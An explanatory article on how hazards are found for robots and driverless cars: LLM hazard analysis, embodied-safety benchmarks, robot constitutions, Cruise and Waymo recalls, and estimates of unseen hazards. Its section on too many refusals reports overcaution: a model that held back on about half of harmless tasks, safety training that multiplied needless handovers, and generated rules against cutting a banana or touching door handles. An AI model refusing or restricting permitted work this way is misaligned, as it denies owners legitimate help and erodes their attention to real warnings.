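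Some models find far more unsafe commands than others. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, had models from five vendors analyze an emergency brake, a medical infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing system. GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe commands per system, and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. When the researchers reran four of the models with other random seeds, each model's lists stayed similar in length, so chance in a single run does not explain the gap.

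For each command, the software created a slot for each of the four ways a command can be unsafe under STPA. The model had to fill each slot or explain why it did not apply, so short lists could not result from omitting a category by oversight. They could still result from listing too few commands or rejecting too many slots. A longer list may also contain more errors, so the comparison measures how much the models wrote, not how many real hazards they found.

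Tetteh and colleagues also tested the tool on a description of its own design. With a pair of stronger models (Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4), it recovered all eight safety principles that the researchers had derived for such tools, including keeping a record of every call to the model. With a weaker pair, it recovered three. An early run suggested that a stronger constitution made the models cover more of these principles, but the effect disappeared when the researchers repeated the test with fixed settings.

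Engineers can also work through possible dangers with the robot. In *Human-Robot Red Teaming for Safety-Aware Reasoning* (2025), Sheetz and colleagues propose that people and robots challenge each other's assumptions about an environment and explore what could go wrong in it. They demonstrated the approach with robots in a lunar habitat and a household. In the bedroom, a model could point out that cloth on a heater may burn, and the owner could add that the heater has a timer. The fire is easy to foresee once both facts are known, but neither the model nor the owner may have thought of it alone.

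### Dangers missing from the tests

High scores on these benchmarks are weak evidence that a model can handle hazards the benchmarks omit. For EmbodiSafety, researchers chose the kinds of risk and used GPT-5.6 to turn them into scenarios. For the photographs in ASIMOV, Gemini 1.5 Pro was used to generate both the dangers and the rules, and was also the model tested. Any danger it failed to generate was missing from the rules and the questions, so it did not lower the score.

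The injury reports answer part of this objection well. Like the accident reports Suokas used to test hazard analyses, they record harm whether or not anyone foresaw it, and hundreds of thousands of new ones arrive every year. But they describe accidents in a world where people do the housework. A person usually smells that milk has gone off and pours it away, so hospitals rarely get to record what happens when a robot that can't smell serves it.

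Tests that use human judgment as the standard can also miss dangers that most raters don't recognize. If most raters see nothing wrong with pouring ammonia into a bucket of bleach, a model that objects loses a point. Jindal and colleagues discarded written scenarios on which their five raters disagreed too much. This made the correct answers more reliable, but it may have removed dangers that only one rater recognized.

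Combining lists from several vendors' models will probably still leave gaps, because the models learn from much of the same public text and are likely to overlook some of the same things. Capture-recapture has the same problem when a company compares lists from two teams of analysts. A model can still be a valuable addition to an engineering team, because the public text covers chemistry, medicine, child care and fire safety, and few teams have experts in all of these.

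### Too many rules and too many refusals

A robot can avoid many hazards by doing very little. In EmbodiSafety, Claude Opus 5.5 never simply went ahead with a harmful request. But it also did not simply go ahead with 49.2 percent of the harmless single-image tasks and 42.1 percent of the harmless sequences. Instead, it refused, asked a question, added precautions or handed over to a person. An owner who is asked about every other harmless task may soon approve them all without reading the questions.

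Extra safety training can make a model hold back more often when a task is harmless. Cui and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 40,000 examples. Afterward it gave complete answers on 27.4 percent of sequences, up from 13.1 percent, and stopped going ahead with harmful requests. But it also held back in 71.9 percent of harmless sequences, up from 47.4 percent, and handed over to a person in 55.6 percent of the cases it could have fixed itself, up from 7.1 percent.

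Written rules have similar side effects. During a live demonstration, Sermanet and colleagues' system objected to cutting a banana because it classified the banana as fragile. One generated rule barred the robot from touching door handles without adult supervision. The researchers did not solve either problem in general, and they argue that people must edit the rules for each place, because some health care facilities might want the door rule. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in embodied AI, likewise concludes that general common sense is not enough for specialized deployments.

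More rules don't reliably help. Ten rounds of amendment lowered the average score of Asimov's Three Laws from 75.1 to 67.7 percent. Sermanet and colleagues also warn that rules in a long constitution may conflict, and that amended rules tend to become general and resemble one another. They found a better compromise in a constitution of 32 rules inspired by science fiction. It scored 82.3 percent, two points below the best constitution, and is about 12,500 characters long, which a household could read in ten minutes.

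## Records of deployed robots and the hazards not yet seen

Benchmarks and hazard lists contain only dangers that people have imagined or already encountered, but deployed robots also run into others. The fullest public record of these dangers is for driverless cars, because their operators in the United States must report crashes and safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes the recall reports. A driverless car recall is usually a software update, and the report describes what the old software did wrong.

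### Pulling over after a collision

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The car steered right and braked hard but still hit her. After stopping, it tried to pull over and dragged her 20 feet, which left her trapped and seriously injured, according to IoT World Today's *Cruise Recalls, Updates Its Self-Driving Cars After Accident*.

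Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains how the software chose between pulling over and staying put after a collision. It considered features such as who else was involved, where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. Pulling over often makes sense, since a car standing in a traffic lane can cause another crash. In this case, the software mistook the collision for a side impact and chose to pull over.

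Cruise treated the failure as a detection error. It recalled 950 systems and changed its collision-detection software so that a car in the same situation would stay where it was. On this account, the requirement existed but the car carried it out badly. But the report mentions no separate rule against moving while someone may be lying in front of or under the car. Such a rule would have kept the car still even when the software misjudged the impact. If the software had no such rule, the crash also exposed a missing requirement.

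Ordinary test driving would probably not have revealed the problem. Cruise spent about three weeks searching its driving data and running simulations, and estimated that a collision of this kind with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A hundred cars each driving 50,000 miles a year could easily go two years without one.

### Two rules about school buses

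American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights. Waymo's driverless cars had this rule, along with a rule against holding up priority vehicles, which include school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, describes how the two rules conflicted. A car would stop for a bus, calculate that it might be in the way of that bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on while the red lights were still flashing.

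The rule about priority vehicles had caused no such trouble until a software release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car as blocking a bus. Each rule was reasonable alone, but the software lacked a requirement about which should take precedence. Designers can easily overlook such requirements because there are so many combinations. A set of 200 rules, for example, has 19,900 pairs that might conflict.

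Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour and then drove past a bus. Engineers identified the cause in October, and between November 5 and 17 the company updated all 3,067 affected cars so that staying stopped for the bus took priority. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

The update did not end the violations. The Austin school district reported five more incidents that November after Waymo said it had updated the software (Axios, 2025, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*). The district had counted 19 incidents when an NHTSA official wrote to Waymo on November 24 (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The total had reached 24 by mid-January (Ekbatani, 2026, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*), even though Waymo had tested its software on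 the district's buses in December. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall had fixed the defect. The agency said that most of the incidents had happened after Waymo finished the update (Reuters, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*).

The kind of failure therefore changed. In September 2025, Waymo had not written down which of two rules took priority. A year later it had, but its cars still passed school buses.

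### Flooded roads, closed lanes and a hidden officer

Sometimes a car detects a danger correctly, but its rule for responding is too weak. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as slowing but not stopping for such water on faster roads. The same day, Waymo began keeping its cars off these roads when and where flooding was more likely, and started work on a permanent fix.

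In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs announcing closed ramps and into freeway construction zones. On May 18, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognize the zone, so the cause could have been wrong priorities, poor perception, or both. Waymo's update addressed both possibilities and slowed cars wherever they detected a possible construction zone. Waymo also added more help from remote staff. It began to resume freeway trips on June 25.

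Recall documents list eight more incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and another three on November 9 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11. To return, the company must prove that its cars can safely handle construction zones and emergency scenes (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). This was Waymo's second freeway halt in California that year, and it stopped freeway trips in its other markets too (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). It then recalled 4,488 cars before it had a remedy. By this time the problem was clearly one of execution, since Waymo must have known that its cars should stay out of closed lanes.

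Another recall in the same week concerned police officers who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo car had followed an officer's directions, but something briefly blocked the officer from view and a collision followed. The requirement is presumably that an order to stop remains in force while the officer is out of sight, which human drivers rarely need to be told. Like the robot that has loosened a jar lid, the car has to remember a fact that its cameras no longer show.

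### Homes, hospitals and warehouses

The record for other robots is thin and mostly anecdotal. In 2016, Jesse Newton of Arkansas described on Facebook how a robot vacuum had driven through dog mess at night and spread it around the house. The robot had kept off the stairs and followed its schedule, but it had no requirement about dog mess, a gap that owners discovered in service. Five years later its maker, iRobot, sold a model with a camera trained to avoid pet waste.

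In December 2018, an automated machine in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. The danger depended on the can's contents, since puncturing a can of soup would have been only a nuisance.

Hospitals have much more data on surgical robots. The US Food and Drug Administration received more than 10,000 reports about them between 2000 and 2013, mostly about malfunctions. But surgeons steer those machines by hand, so the reports contain little about how a robot that chooses its own actions might go wrong.

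Suppliers sell tens of millions of consumer robots a year, but no public source counts the robots' working hours to compare with their accidents. Delayed harm is especially likely to go unrecorded. If the home robot's blanket caught fire at six in the morning, investigators would find a heater and burned cloth but might never ask whether the robot had put the blanket there.

### What a clean record can prove

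Suppose a robot has worked for a long time without a particular accident. If the accident has probability p in each trial, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent and solving for p gives the *rule of three*:

p ≤ 3/n, approximately, with 95 percent confidence.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. If a thousand homes use the robot every evening for a year and it scalds nobody in those 365,000 trials, the true rate could still be one scald in about 122,000 evenings. At that rate, there would be 300 scalds a year in 100,000 homes.

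Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on driverless car safety for about 30 years, gives similar advice in *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018). He recommends testing for three to ten times the distance that should separate serious mishaps. If the goal is 100 million miles between mishaps, ten times that distance is a billion miles, or roughly 25 round trips on every road in the world.

A record without collisions is weak evidence of safety when it covers few incidents. Waymo reported no collisions in the 11 closed-lane incidents of October and November 2026. The exact formula, which is better than the approximation for so few incidents, gives an upper limit of 24 percent on the collision rate at 95 percent confidence. Even that limit may be too low, because three of the incidents happened on the same day and may have had the same cause.

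The trials must also resemble later operation. Waymo's cars covered many miles before the August 2025 release, but those miles gave no evidence about a conflict that the release exposed. For delayed harm, each trial must also last long enough for it to appear.

### A hundred kinds of surprise or a hundred thousand

Testing can reduce risk as well as measure it, because engineers can fix each problem they find. Koopman gives an example of how much the reduction can depend on the number of different problems. Suppose a driverless car meets one unsafe surprise per million miles, and its makers test it for a billion miles. They will see about a thousand surprises, which may be of a few kinds or a great many. The table shows both cases, assuming that all kinds are equally common and that every fix succeeds.

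| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between surprises of any one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Average appearances of each kind during testing | 10 | 0.01 |
| Kinds that appear at least once | practically all | about 1,000 |
| Miles between surprises before fixes | 1 million | 1 million |
| Miles between surprises after fixes | over 20 billion | 1.01 million |

A billion miles of testing makes the car almost perfectly safe if there are 100 kinds of hazard. If there are 100,000 kinds, the same amount of driving lets the makers fix about a thousand problems, but the car is only 1 percent better because 99 percent of the kinds never appeared.

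Driving almost certainly lies between these cases, with some common surprises and a long series of rare ones, so the gains from fixes start large and then shrink. Koopman calls such a distribution *heavy-tailed*. He points out in the same slides that closed courses and simulations don't solve the problem, because they test only what people have thought of.

### Estimating what is still unseen

A team that keeps good incident records can estimate which of these situations it is in. The method is the *Good–Turing estimate*, which I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed during their work on wartime codes:

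chance that the next incident is of a new kind ≈ n₁/N

N is the number of incidents so far, and n₁ is the number of kinds of incident that have occurred exactly once. If many kinds have occurred only once, there are probably many more that have not yet occurred.

Suppose a fleet of home robots had 50 incidents in a million working hours. People tripped over the robot in 30 of them, it dropped dishes in 14, and the other six were each of a kind that happened only once. The estimated share of future incidents that will be of a new kind is 6/50, or 12 percent. Even if engineers eliminated every kind of incident they had seen, they should expect about six incidents per million hours of kinds they had not seen.

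The estimate works well in Koopman's example. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises would each be the only one of its kind, so the formula gives 99 percent, which is correct. With 100 kinds, it gives almost zero. Unlike capture-recapture on hazard lists, the estimate does not depend on which hazards analysts thought of.

But someone has to decide what counts as a kind. Waymo's recall report describes 13 entries into construction zones in April and May 2026. If all 13 are one kind, n₁ is zero and the formula gives a zero chance that the next incident will be of a new kind. If every entry differs in some detail that matters to the software, n₁ is 13 and that chance becomes 100%. Engineers could reasonably group incidents that one fix would prevent, but they learn which ones those are only after trying the fix. The formula also assumes that incidents are independent, but seven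 of the 13 entries happened on one day. And it estimates how often new kinds will occur but not how bad they will be, so even if the six unusual incidents in the homes were all spilled drinks, the next could be a fire.

### Operating with hazards nobody has found

Car makers have a standard, ISO 21448 (2022), for harm that occurs although nothing in the car is broken, for example because its designers did not foresee a situation. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers should make the known hazardous scenarios safe, search for unknown ones, and give reasons to believe that the remaining risk is acceptable.

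A blanket on a heater starts out as an unknown hazardous scenario. It becomes known when an analyst thinks of it, and it stops being hazardous once the robot reliably avoids heaters. Scenarios that no analyst thinks of are harder to deal with, but developers have several ways to limit the damage from them.

They can restrict where and when the robot works. Waymo did this with flooded roads on the day of the incident, long before it had a software solution. A restriction can also prevent harms that nobody has identified. If the home robot never enters bedrooms, it cannot tidy them, but it also cannot put anything on a bedroom heater, under a pillow or into a crib.

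Developers can release the robot in stages. Waymo tests on closed courses and then in phases on public roads, and its cars had driven on California freeways for years before it offered public rides there in November 2025. The entries into construction zones still happened the following spring. A small trial is unlikely to reveal a rare hazard. If a hazard causes one fire per 10,000 robots per year, a year-long trial in 100 homes has about a 1 percent chance of revealing it, while a million homes would have about 100 fires a year. The season also matters, because a trial from April to September would include few heaters in use. Staged release therefore mainly limits how many people a hazard reaches before anyone notices it.

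Monitoring can detect a problem before it does harm, as Waymo's did when the first car drove past a school bus without hitting anyone. It works best when people know what to count. Waymo already treated passing a school bus as a violation, so it noticed when the rate rose. The maker of a home robot could not count blankets on heaters in the same way until it had thought of that hazard.

A robot can also ask a person for help. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, an essay on driverless cars, considers remote assistants essential for unusual situations and gives four conditions for relying on them:

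- The car must know when to ask.
- The assistant must understand the situation, including what happened before the call.
- The assistant must have enough time and enough control over the car to resolve it.
- The assistant must rarely make mistakes, because the car usually can't detect them.

Recognizing when a robot needs help is a serious obstacle, since machine learning systems tend to be overconfident in situations they were not trained for. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* likewise concludes that driverless cars need a way to detect that they are facing a surprise. The remote assistant also needs enough information about the situation. In the Cruise case, an assistant who saw only a stopped car and a clear lane ahead might well have approved pulling over. There can also be too few staff to help when many cars are confused at once, which Koopman warns may happen in a power outage.

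### Standards for other robots

Standards for robots in factories and homes deal mainly with physical hazards. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the ISO safety standard for industrial robots, now includes guidance on robots that share a workspace with people, such as limits on contact force. ISO 13482, published in 2014, is the established standard for personal care robots, including mobile servants, and ISO has been revising it to cover more kinds of service robot. Both standards rely on manufacturers to identify their own machines' hazards through a risk assessment, so they offer little help to a manufacturer that overlooks a hazard such as a heater.

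Cutting the power, one of the oldest safety measures, makes most industrial robots safe, but a two-legged humanoid needs power to balance and may fall on someone without it. ISO began work in 2025 on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for mobile industrial robots that must actively keep their balance.

### Is find-and-fix working?

Crash rates are the best evidence that it is. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They had 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, which works out to about 3 such crashes instead of 58. For crashes with any reported injury, the reduction was 82 percent, but it varied widely by type of crash.

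| Type of crash with any injury | Expected for human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |

These totals are evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the heavy tail. They include crashes from both familiar and completely new causes. If the cars were meeting huge numbers of unforeseen situations that often ended in serious injury, there would have been far more than three such crashes. Even allowing for chance, the expected number over that distance is very probably below nine.

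The comparison has limits. Waymo made it, though from crash reports that it must file by law. The human benchmark excludes freeways, where Waymo had its most persistent trouble in 2026. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads. A disaster that happens once in several billion miles could also be absent from the record so far. A low crash rate does not show that learning from incidents reduced it, because the cars may have been better than human drivers from the start.

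Koopman is much less confident about find-and-fix, arguing that there are practically infinitely many unusual situations, many of them new combinations of ordinary things. For example, a stop sign on a fixed pole with someone's hand on it means "stop, then go", but the same sign on a pole held by a construction worker means "stop until I turn it around". Koopman thinks an acceptable level of remaining risk is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all, and adds that training a car on a known problem may not fix it, perhaps because companies now train one large network to do most of the driving.

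Waymo's record in 2026 supports this last point more than it supports the argument from infinite variety. School buses and closed lanes are common, and the company already knew about both problems when they recurred. The heavy-tail example is pessimistic even though it assumes that every fix succeeds, whereas with the school buses the difficulty seems to have been the fix itself.

Both sides can be right, since Waymo's cars injure people much less often than human drivers do on city streets, but some specific dangerous behaviors have persisted despite repeated attempts to remove them. Neither observation is reassuring about home robots, which have no human benchmark and no count of operating hours. Unlike most of a car's mistakes, some of a home robot's will cause harm only long after the robot has parked.

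### What incident reports leave out

Reports depend on what people notice and choose to disclose. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA about the San Francisco crash omitted that the car had dragged the pedestrian, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. Human drivers report even less. Waymo's page cites an NHTSA estimate that the police never hear of 60 percent of crashes with only property damage and 32 percent of those with injuries. Waymo adjusts its benchmark for minor injuries to account for this, but not its benchmark for serious ones. Its crash rates also leave out near misses, so a car that passes a school bus without touching anyone does not affect them.

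Hindsight makes missing requirements look more obvious than they were. Anyone could write "do not pull over with a person under the car" after the Cruise crash, but beforehand it was one of countless rules that somebody might have written. In some cases, it is hard even afterward to tell whether a requirement was missing or was not met. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, and the child suffered minor injuries. NHTSA's *PE26001 Open Resume* (2026) mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Such a crash could happen because a car has no rule to drive more slowly in such a scene, or because it has the rule and slows down too little. Someone who knows the outcome may still feel sure that the rule was missing.

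Poor data on exposure, meaning how much the robots did in a given period, can make it impossible to judge a fix. Waymo's recall reports describe 13 entries into construction zones in the 38 days from April 11 to May 18, 2026, before the software update, and 11 closed-lane incidents in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9, after it. If the cars drove three times as many freeway miles in the autumn, the update cut the rate per mile by more than half, but if they drove fewer, it may have achieved nothing. The reports do not give the mileage for either period.
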